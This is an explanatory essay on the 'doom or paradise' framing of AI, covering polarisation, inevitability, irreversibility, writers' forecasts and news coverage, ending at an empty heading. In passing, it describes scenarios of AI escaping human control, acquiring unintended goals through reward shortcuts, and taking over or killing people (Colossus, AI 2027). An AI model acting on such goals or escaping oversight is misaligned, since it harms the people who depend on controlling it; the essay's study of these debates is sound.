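# Doom or Paradise: The Two-Sided Debate about AI, and Whether Technological Outcomes Can Be Reversed

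## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that can do what otherwise takes human intelligence, such as holding a conversation, writing software or planning a project. Public debate about AI often considers only two outcomes, either a catastrophe as severe as human extinction or a paradise without disease and poverty. Many people in the debate also talk as though the outcome is already determined and all anyone can do is wait to see which it will be.

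On 19 October 2016, at the opening of a research centre in Cambridge, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. A frame is a selection of some aspects of a subject that suggests how to understand and judge it. Hawking's statement uses a binary frame, which presents AI as having only two possible outcomes, catastrophe and paradise.

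The sentence is starker than the rest of the speech. In the full transcript, part of the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, Hawking also spoke of autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many and disruption to the economy, all short of the end of the world. He said AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", so he treated neither outcome as inevitable. The day after, ShortList's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen* left the good outcome out of its headline, though the article quoted both halves of the sentence.

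A binary frame can be accurate. Hawking's sentence will have been a fair summary if advanced AI either permanently escapes human control or permanently stays under it.

### The camps, and who draws them

By September 2026 journalists were grouping people in the AI debate into camps, as well as classifying the possible outcomes. The news agency AFP published a guide to what it called "warring camps", which ran in South Africa as eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). AFP's guide appeared just after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down, a call reported in Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026).

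AFP's "doomers" come mostly from AI companies, universities or both. Amodei heads the list, which also includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who led the warnings after ChatGPT's release in 2022; Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. AFP contrasts them with the "accelerationists", who believe that technological progress is inevitable and benefits society, and who make their fortunes from technology's success. This group includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. AFP places several large firms in a "cautious middle" between the two groups. OpenAI warns about AI's dangers while accelerating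 its development, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon talk about safety while working to keep regulation to a minimum.

This map uses different criteria for different camps. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, appears among the accelerationists because he thinks the warnings of existential danger are overblown. That is a belief about risk, and a person can hold it without any view on how fast AI should be built. AFP grouped the companies in the middle by how they handle politics, regardless of what their leaders believe. "Doomer" (for people who stress catastrophic risk from AI) and "booster" (for people who want it built faster) are press labels, and often hostile ones. Amodei himself is critical of "doomerism", which he thinks peaked between 2023 and 2024 and often came in exaggerated language, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may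 not be ready for advanced AI* (2026).

Other journalists have divided the debate differently. On the day of AFP's guide, Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) introduced the dispute through two men: Amodei, who warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Huang, who called that nonsense. Eleven days later, McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, denied that there were two opposing sides and described a range of competing voices. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* includes people AFP left out, who are alarmed by the practical problems that chatbots and deepfake videos already cause. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) examined a different supposed split, between researchers in AI ethics and researchers in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue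 what people intend), and called it a false binary too.

These maps cover a few dozen prominent people, and readers could easily take them as answers to three separate questions. Whether the debate is polarised depends on what people think now. Whether the course of AI is inevitable depends on the choices still open before an outcome arrives, and whether the outcome could be undone depends on the choices left afterwards. Hawking's views show how different these questions are, because he named both extremes, belonged to neither camp, and thought the bad outcome could be avoided.

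### Polarisation and ambivalence

Polarisation, in the sense that matters for the AI debate, means that opinions cluster at two opposed ends with few in between. Researchers use the word more loosely. *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses and does not present the list as complete. Four of the nine can be measured just by counting how many people hold each opinion, yet they can give very different results. Suppose two towns of 100 people each place themselves on a scale from 0 (AI will bring paradise) to 1 (AI will bring catastrophe). In Town A, 98 people choose the midpoint and one person chooses each end. In Town B, 50 people choose each end.

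| Measure | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread: highest opinion minus lowest | 1 | 1 |
| Dispersion: average distance from the mean | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Coverage: share of ten equal bins with nobody in them | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Regionalisation: number of empty gaps between occupied bins | 2 | 1 |

The towns are equally polarised if measured by spread, and placid Town A is the more polarised if measured by regionalisation. Only dispersion captures the difference that most people would see at once. A press guide that lists the most quotable people on each side in effect measures spread. It could be accurate about everyone it names even if the wider population resembled Town A.

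Town B has the theoretical maximum of polarisation. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) follows the standard convention that polarisation is greatest when half of a population sits at each end of the scale and zero when everyone agrees. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, makes clear that polarisation is zero even when everyone agrees on an extreme position, so a country in which every adult expected catastrophe would not be polarised. The review also distinguishes polarised opinion from two things often mistaken for it: affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other group, and perceived polarisation, which is how far apart people believe the parties to be.

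Leaders and the public can also differ. Bramson and colleagues recount the argument that focusing on America's political elite has hidden stable or even declining polarisation on cultural questions among everyone else. The camps in Silicon Valley are therefore weak evidence of what people who have never heard of those camps think.

Ambivalence means holding both a positive and a negative evaluation of the same object. Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, distinguish it from uncertainty, since an ambivalent person may be very confident of both evaluations, and from indifference, which is the lack of either. People seem prone to ambivalence about AI. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes a questionnaire by Schepman and Rodway that scored favourable and unfavourable attitudes to AI separately and showed that the two can coexist. In their later work, favourable attitudes were associated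 with general trust and unfavourable ones with distrust of corporations, which suggests that hope and fear about AI have partly separate sources. A survey that asks only whether AI is good or bad cannot detect ambivalence, because it places a person with strong hopes and strong fears at the same midpoint as someone who does not care.

Many powerful organisations also want to believe two popular stories about AI that lead to conflicting policies, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026). One story supports a slowdown and global cooperation, and the other supports a national race against China.

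### Four claims inside the word "inevitable"

Inevitability is the claim that something will happen whatever anyone chooses. Accelerationists make this claim, but so does Amodei, whom AFP lists first among the doomers. He wrote in a January 2026 essay that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

Many such statements reflect technological determinism, a family of views that technology develops by its own logic, or shapes society more than society shapes it. Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, distinguishes hard determinists, who think technology evolves independently of social influence, from soft determinists, who think technological and social forces interact.

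A claim of inevitability can't be tested until it is clear what is supposed to be inevitable, and there are at least four possibilities. The discovery claim is that somebody will find the invention, and the development claim is that somebody will turn it into a working product. The adoption claim is that the product will come into wide use, and the outcome claim is that wide use will have a particular social result. Each claim requires more people to act in a particular way than the one before it, so evidence for the discovery claim gives very little support to the outcome claim.

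The discovery claim looks strong for the telephone. Antonio Meucci, Philipp Reis, Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell all worked on the device, and although people still dispute whether Gray and Bell reached it independently, its invention hardly depended on one man. Development followed, with money from a Boston lawyer among Bell's backers. Adoption was less steady. About 42% of American households had a telephone by 1929, but the share fell in the Depression.

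The outcome claims proved inaccurate. Fischer (1990), in a study of American telephone advertising, found that promoters saw the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and expected people to use it the same way. Customers instead used it to gossip and socialize, despite the industry's resistance. Managers kept marketing it as a practical tool until the 1920s, when, according to Reed, they noticed that more Americans were buying cars than telephones and changed the advertisements.

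Critics were no better at forecasting than promoters. In 1909 the sociologist Charles Horton Cooley complained that a mesh of wider contacts had broken up the intimacy of the neighbourhood, which Collectors Weekly's *Don't Panic* reads as an attack on the telephone. But Fischer concluded in his 1992 book *America Calling*, in a line Rayman quotes, that the telephone "did not radically alter American ways of life"; people used it to pursue their existing lives more vigorously. Reed, reviewing the book, found its case for the power of consumers well supported but some of its sampling questionable.

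A determinist could reply that perhaps sociability was the telephone's destiny all along, and the promoters misread the machine. Nothing in Fischer's history strictly rules this out. But a destiny that people can recognise only afterwards is of no use for forecasting, and people who call AI inevitable are offering a forecast. Amodei makes only a development claim, not an outcome claim. He calls the passage inevitable, and then says it is deeply unclear whether our institutions are mature enough to wield the power that comes with it.

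The natural evidence against the development and adoption claims is technological restraint, meaning a decision not to develop or use a technology that appears feasible and useful to someone. Restraint is not evidence against the discovery claim, because people can know how to build something without building it.

### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path-dependent if its later state depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. For example, a path-dependent market might have settled on a rival product if a few early buyers had chosen differently.

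Lock-in is a state that a process does not leave without a large outside push, even if a better state exists. For example, a railway may keep an inferior track gauge because all its trains already fit it.

Lock-in can occur without path dependence, as the contest between the VHS and Betamax videotape formats illustrates. On one account, VHS won because a small early lead grew as rental shops stocked more VHS tapes, which led customers to buy VHS players, which led shops to stock still more. On the other account, VHS recorded for longer, suited buyers better and would have won even if it had started behind. A family with a shelf of VHS tapes would have found it hard to switch formats on either account, but early accidents affected which format won only on the first.

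### What it would take to go back

An outcome is irreversible when returning to the earlier state is impossible or prohibitively difficult. Irreversibility comes in degrees, and three are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies.

Some changes are physically impossible to undo. If the only copy of a manuscript burns, no amount of money and no treaty can restore the text, so the loss can only be prevented.

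People can undo other changes, but only at great cost. In the 1980s a strong dollar made imports cheap and closed many American factories. When the dollar fell, some of those plants could have covered their running costs, but reopening them would have been too expensive. Hawking hoped AI might repair part of the damage of industrialisation, and that damage belongs in this category too, at least where it falls short of extinction.

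The remaining grade covers changes that could be undone, perhaps without being very expensive to undo, but are unlikely to be, given people's incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the leading American AI developers as being in this position. They increasingly agreed that the pace of progress might soon require a slowdown, but no lab could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that would bind everyone at once. A slowdown is not a reversal, but a lab that considered withdrawing a product would face the same rivals. This grade is the easiest to mistake for inevitability, because the two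 look the same from inside any one company.

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. It matters because some outcomes cannot be reversed. It is small where a mistake is easy to correct, and largest for existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term prospects. One possible form of that loss is value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future indefinitely and nobody can revise it.

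Whether an outcome can be reversed is a separate question from whether it is inevitable. Snow will inevitably close the high Alpine passes this winter, but it will melt in spring. People could have avoided hunting the great auk to extinction, though the loss is now permanent. Wide use of an AI system might be impossible to prevent but still possible to correct later, in which case resignation would be a mistake. Human extinction as Hawking described it is avoidable but irreversible, so any useful decisions have to be made before it happens.

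### What the evidence can settle

Speeches, articles and hearings show how speakers present AI, but not how many listeners agree. Surveys can show whether opinion clusters at two extremes, if the questions allow for mixed feelings. Experiments provide the best evidence of how a message affects the people who hear it, though a change in their questionnaire answers may be short-lived.

Philosophical argument can show that a conclusion about inevitability does not follow from its premises, for example when the premises concern discovery and the conclusion concerns outcomes. Historical cases are more useful for refuting claims than for making predictions. A single society that gave up a feasible and useful technology disproves the claim that no society ever does, but it does not establish the odds for AI. Formal models show that a mechanism could produce a pattern such as lock-in, and laboratory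 experiments can check whether real people behave as the model assumes. Bramson and colleagues caution against expecting exact predictions from models this simple.

There is no direct evidence about either ending, because neither has happened. New Savanna's *Five core issues underlying AI debates, a useful classification* (2026) quotes a Cosmos Institute essay by Alex Chalmers, who observes that nobody has seen superintelligence or a fully automated economy. Chalmers writes that the evidence people can gather "underdetermines the conclusion", and they fill the gap with philosophy, political intuition or, sometimes, tribal loyalty.

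## What writers and company leaders have said about doom and paradise

Novelists and film-makers described both doom and paradise long before engineers had built any machines to fear. *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge, surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found four recurring hopes, each with a matching fear. The last column of the table gives a familiar story that contains both the hope and the fear in each pair.

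| Hope | Fear | A story with both |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: people live far longer | Inhumanity: they stop being themselves | The Cybermen of *Doctor Who* replaced their failing bodies with machinery and lost their feelings |
| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs the workers | In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, machines run the factories and most people have nothing useful to do |
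| Gratification: machines satisfy people's desires | Alienation: people stop needing each other | In the film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with his operating system, and his former wife says he can't handle real emotions |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns on its owners | In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States puts a computer in charge of its nuclear weapons, and the computer takes over |

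Cave and Dihal argue that control determines whether AI brings doom or paradise. The same machine can keep its owners in power or overthrow them, depending on whether they still control it.

If the four pairs were independent, there would be sixteen possible futures, and only two would be all hope or all fear. The other fourteen would mix the two, such as a world in which people live to 150 but have nothing to do. But the pairs are not fully independent, because an uprising that killed everyone would also settle the other three. That may be one reason why extinction dominates a debate that began with a much wider set of worries.

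The survey cannot show how likely any of these futures is, because stories need conflict, especially famous ones. Cave and Dihal warn that the hopes and fears may have little to do with what the technology can do, but they think such stories influence how people build and regulate it.

### Forecasts and their conditions

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the modern debate its central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good began the paper by claiming that human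 survival depended on building such a machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, place Good early in a line of writers who presented the rise of AI as unavoidable. But Good's explosion is unavoidable only after somebody has built the first machine, and his happy ending depends on a condition. By 1998 he no longer believed that condition would be met, though his argument for the explosion had not changed. He wrote in an autobiographical note that "extinction" should probably replace "survival" in his opening claim, because international competition would keep anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines.

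Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, remembered as the optimist and the pessimist of the years around 2000, held closer views than those labels suggest. Kurzweil, an inventor, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between people and computers. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read an early copy and was alarmed. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he warned that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and he asked scientists to give up some lines of research. But Joy also reported that Kurzweil gave humanity only a better than even chance of surviving, and complained that such estimates left out "many horrid outcomes that lie short of extinction". Joy thought people could still choose not to build the machines that Kurzweil considered inevitable.

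Marc Andreessen's two essays of 2023 come closest to promising a single good ending. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he dismissed the fear that AI will kill everyone, conceded that bad people will use it to do bad things, and said the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI while the West held back. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he declared that more technology could solve any material problem, but he also wrote "we are not Utopians". Oldenburg and Papyshev agree that he imagines a dramatically better future rather than a perfect one. Even this future can be lost, since he thinks people will die if regulators slow AI down.

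Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is nearly as confident. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity was already "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He expected that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He proposed first solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, but said little about what would happen if the first step failed.

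Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which looks utopian in summary, describes what could happen if everything went right with powerful AI. Amodei thought it might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, and he hoped for similar gains against mental illness and poverty. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. He explained that he usually talked about the dangers because market forces made the technology and many of its benefits seem inevitable to him, whereas the risks were not predetermined, so working on them would make more difference.

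In January 2026 he turned to those risks in *The Adolescence of Technology*. They ranged from AI systems escaping control to economic disruption, for which he borrowed Vonnegut's title. He thought the odds were good if people acted carefully. But he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable, and wrote that its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". By September, about eight months later, this well-informed executive had changed his judgement of what was possible and was asking companies to coordinate on a slowdown. Whether they can do it remains to be seen.

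The bleakest of these works is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of advanced AI since long before ChatGPT. They are nearly certain that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. But they insist that governments can still prevent this, and they ask for an international treaty to do so. They do not promise paradise if governments succeed, since the world would carry on without superintelligence.

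None of these authors thinks that both endings are fixed whatever people do, and several of the supposed extremists make conditional forecasts. Readers easily miss the condition, as ShortList's headline writer did with Hawking's. Good dropped his own condition when he stopped believing that anyone would meet it. Other writers, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject both endings.

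### What happens when researchers code the texts

A few essays picked for their fame could easily give a false picture of what company leaders write. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) used explicit rules to choose the texts. Pérez-Urbina first listed 19 people with power over how AI is funded and built, mostly heads of AI companies and partners in venture capital firms. A search found 32 essays, opinion pieces and book chapters of at least 750 words published since 2017. Pérez-Urbina kept two texts from each of the seven authors who had written most on the subject, 14 in all.

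The "doctrine" of the title is an excessive trust in technology's ability to solve social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences as expressing or contradicting it, counted them per 1,000 words, and gave the more forceful kinds double weight. Suppose a 2,000-word essay has six sentences calling technology the engine of progress, worth two points each, and four that prize efficiency, worth one point each. Those are rates of three and two per 1,000 words, so the essay gets (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points. If its answers to critics add 2 points in favour of the doctrine, and everything that counts against the doctrine comes to 5, its adherence score is 10 − 5 = 5. A second score, for balance, divides the smaller total by the sum of both, giving 5/15, or about 0.33. A perfectly balanced text would score 0.5.

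The two most common themes by far were that technology will create a better or even utopian world and that it is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Ten of the 14 texts contained both. The executives also often admitted risks, but in 13 texts they went on to manage, justify or resolve the concern in technology's favour. The other text, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged no concerns. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy scored furthest in the opposite direction. Pérez-Urbina classed his *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign" optimism because Amodei tempered his hopes with doubts and non-technological remedies.

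These scores measure a text's leaning and cannot show whether its author is wrong. A writer gains points for refuting a worry, even if the refutation is unsound, and twice as many for proposing a technical remedy. For example, a car executive who responded to concerns about crashes by recommending seat belts would score as a believer in the doctrine.

Pérez-Urbina also reports a marked polarisation after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because the highest and lowest scores both come from late 2023 onwards. The evidence for this is weak. Ten of the 14 texts date from after the launch, and a larger group tends to have a wider range even if nobody's views have changed. Only two authors, the investor Vinod Khosla and Google's Sundar Pichai, have texts from both before and after the launch. Both became much more enthusiastic, which suggests a shift towards optimism more than a split. Pérez-Urbina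 cautions that the same author may write differently for different audiences.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared fewer texts but covered a wider range of opinion. They chose one statement from each of three groups: MIRI's *The Problem* for those who fear extinction, Andreessen's manifesto for the accelerationists, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for scholars concerned with harms such as surveillance and racial bias. They examined the future described in each text, who wins and loses in it, the role of science, and how much human choice can affect the outcome.

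Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as predetermined unless people adopt the remedy each one proposes. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments halt the development of superintelligence, Andreessen expects abundance unless regulators obstruct the market, and DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequality unless communities organise against it.

"Predetermined" is too strong a word for that. A doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics still believes the patient can be saved. But the three groups each tend to recognise only one remedy, which leaves little room for partial measures. DAIR also shows that people can think this way without predicting either doom or paradise. Its members reject both pictures and hold that declining to build a harmful system is a legitimate choice.

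### Who gains from talk of extremes

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance of this within the next decade was above 10%. People in the industry call such a number a p(doom), for "probability of doom". At about the same time Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, told television audiences that humans might not be here in five years.

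Critics first objected to putting a number on the probability of doom. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggested that people who find the question too tangled make up a number. Data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argued that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and that it distracts from what is really going on. She also changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to the more specific "by 2030".

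The wider charge is that talk of doom exaggerates AI's power, benefits the companies that make it and hides the harm it already does. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that AI is already causing harm and that constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse, a claim that experiments could partly test. Marcus does not think the people giving the warnings are frauds. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and called some of Coxon's claims true and others speculative.

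Pérez-Urbina makes a similar criticism of predictions of paradise. If AI is inevitable and certain to bring shared prosperity, huge investments seem justified and anyone who urges caution seems to oppose progress. Predictions of doom and paradise could then both make AI products look more capable, since a machine able to end the world must also be able to do routine business work such as accounting.

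However, a sincere forecaster might also predict both extremes in the same speech, because both can follow from the belief that AI will become extremely capable. Someone who learns that a new engine is ten times as powerful should expect faster journeys and worse crashes. Similarly, someone who expects AI to become extremely capable has reason to think very good and very bad outcomes are both more likely, while someone who expects it to stall should think both are less likely.

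The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the charge that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms, or win regulation that shuts out competitors. He points out that people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to give them, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Amodei was already discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, an adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI proposed that AI labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how it would help raise money.

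The early dates are Alexander's best evidence. Listeners learn nothing from a warning that an executive would have issued whether or not he believed it, but Amodei had no AI company to promote in 2013. This answers the accusation of a plot, though regulation prompted by sincere people could still protect large companies. Andreessen himself made this milder charge in 2023, comparing AI's critics to the Baptists who believed in Prohibition and the bootleggers who profited from it.

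People can also question the motives of both sides. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups with an interest in avoiding regulation are promoting the story that AI safety is a Big Tech plot. If a claim were false whenever it helped somebody, both the warnings about AI and the attacks on those warnings would be false.

In a subtler, psychological version of the charge, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested in 2017 that technology executives imagine a ruthless, all-consuming AI because they run ruthless companies. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post on Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, parodies this reasoning by claiming that physicists imagine black holes, stars that suck in everything around them, because superstar physicists drain resources from the humanities.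 Black holes exist anyway, and a resemblance between a belief and its believers is easy to find but has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

That autumn Alexander had a long public quarrel with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has doubted AI doom for years. On 20 September Alexander challenged him to a live debate, and Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) objected that live debates "reduce a complex issue to a dichotomy" and reward put-downs. He accepted that AI has real dangers but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips.

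Pinker thinks that believers in doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human level. He reminded Pinker of failed predictions, including Pinker's doubt in 2022 that larger models would overcome mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 managed that easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question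 about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander added that skills rise together in AI, as they do in people and animals, and that the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

Alexander has a much stronger case about the course of progress. His point about skills is weaker as evidence of one underlying ability, since each generation of models has had more computing power and data, which could improve many separate skills at once. But his argument requires only machines that surpass people at most things, not a single ability or an all-knowing machine, so Pinker's attack on omniscience doesn't apply to it. Alexander does not refute Pinker's point about experiments. However clever a machine is, it may have to run trials to learn a new drug's side effects, and trials take time.

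They needed to discuss how much power additional intelligence gives its owner. Pinker had come close to that question in an earlier email exchange, which Hanania published in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* after writing about diminishing returns to intelligence. If returns diminish steeply, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still be unable to overpower humanity.

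Pinker and Alexander also differ over motive. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, lists questions for a podcast interview with Pinker, including whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Alexander's case does not depend on the answer, because a machine could be dangerous without a general desire for power. Robbins (2026), in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, sums up Alexander's worry as machines that acquire goals their builders never intended, by generalising wrongly from their training or finding shortcuts to rewards.

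Pinker and Alexander do answer each other on whether AI's dependence on people protects against an apocalypse. According to Robbins, Pinker thinks it does, because people produce the chips and electricity that AI needs, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of that production themselves. Observers can gather evidence on this part of the dispute by tracking how much of the supply chain people put under AI's control.

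On 23 November, Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write. Pinker quoted the ending that moves from paradise to doom, in which AI cures most diseases, abolishes poverty and then kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. The forecast also has a second ending, in which developers slow down and people keep control. Pinker noted with some relish that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away. But that was the date for the arrival of extremely capable AI, years before the extinction in the passage he quoted.

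He put Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker, who calls such figures "moods with decimal points", and credits Alexander with defending the practice of calculating them. Pinker is right that nobody can derive the number from a record of past extinctions. But it still shows that Alexander thinks humanity will probably survive, which few people would guess from the label "doomer".

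Robbins noticed that Pinker and Alexander agree on much of the policy. Both think AI is dangerous and want it regulated, and neither wants to ban the technology in its current form. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause. Alexander would go further and limit computing power. He thinks that in the long run, either alignment research succeeds or humanity must permanently forbid minds smarter than its own.

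## How news coverage and US Senate hearings describe AI

Most people who know of Amodei's essays or Pinker's quarrel with Alexander know of them from the news, and journalists decide which parts to pass on. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) cites an earlier study that described coverage as moving between a utopian "helping hand" and a dystopian "Frankenstein". If that is right, the press presents AI as one extreme or the other even when the original essays do not. Testing this requires counting stories of each kind, because a frightening headline is easy to find.

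### How content analysis works

Researchers usually count with content analysis, which uses fixed rules to turn texts into numbers. Pérez-Urbina's scoring of executives' essays was a small example. Researchers first choose a sample, which limits what they can conclude, since a sample of newspapers can't show what people hear on television. They then write a coding scheme, a list of questions to answer about every text, such as whether an article emphasizes AI's benefits more than its drawbacks. Finally, two or more people code some of the same texts separately, to check that the answers don't depend on who is reading.

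The simplest check is the percentage of texts on which the coders agree, but this can mislead when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each marks five as predicting doom, but none of the articles they mark are the same. They disagree about those ten articles and agree about the other 90, so their agreement is 90%, even though they never agreed that an article predicts doom.

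Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of reliability, corrects for this by comparing the coders' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Two coders who each marked five of the 100 articles at random would disagree on about 9.5 of them. The actual coders disagreed on ten, so alpha is 1 − 10/9.5, or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than guessing. If each coder had marked 50 articles and they had still disagreed on ten, we would expect about 50 disagreements by chance, and alpha would be about 0.8, which researchers generally consider good.

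### Three American newspapers before ChatGPT

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles with AI as a central topic from the websites of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, ending five months before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded them on 40 variables, with intercoder reliability (alpha) generally above 0.80.

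Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. That lead depends heavily on *The Wall Street Journal*, which published 100 of the 208 articles and was by far the most favourable. If the three papers were weighted equally, benefits would lead by only about 42% to 40%.

These figures measure whether an article is favourable or unfavourable, not how extreme it is. For example, an article reporting that software reads X-rays well counts as favourable even if it makes no utopian claims. The more detailed codes are better evidence of how extreme the coverage was. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53% of articles, was that AI had shortcomings, and the most common benefit, mentioned in 57%, was that it worked well. Nine per cent mentioned unforeseen risks or a technology running out of control, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Only five articles mentioned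 fears of massive job losses.

Grand promises of an AI paradise were also rare. Most articles contained none, and complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common. When grand promises did appear, they usually took up a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. Ninety per cent of the articles were mainly about the present, but when journalists compared the present with the future, they mostly expected improvement.

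Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether each article cited people with a stake in the AI product it discussed, including university researchers who had worked on it.

| Sources cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% | 8% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| No invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% | 17% |

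Journalists choose sources to suit the story, so favourable coverage that quotes companies doesn't prove that the companies persuaded them. For example, a reporter might call the company about a product launch but the suspect's lawyer about a wrongful arrest. Reporters who quote only people invested in the technology can also still be critical. Among such articles, 38% of those in *The New York Times* emphasised drawbacks, often because the journalists raised their own objections, compared with 7% of those in *The Wall Street Journal*.

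Newspapers also covered AI unusually little that year. Coverage had peaked in 2019 and surged again in 2023, so these articles are a poor guide to what newspapers print now.

### What changed after ChatGPT

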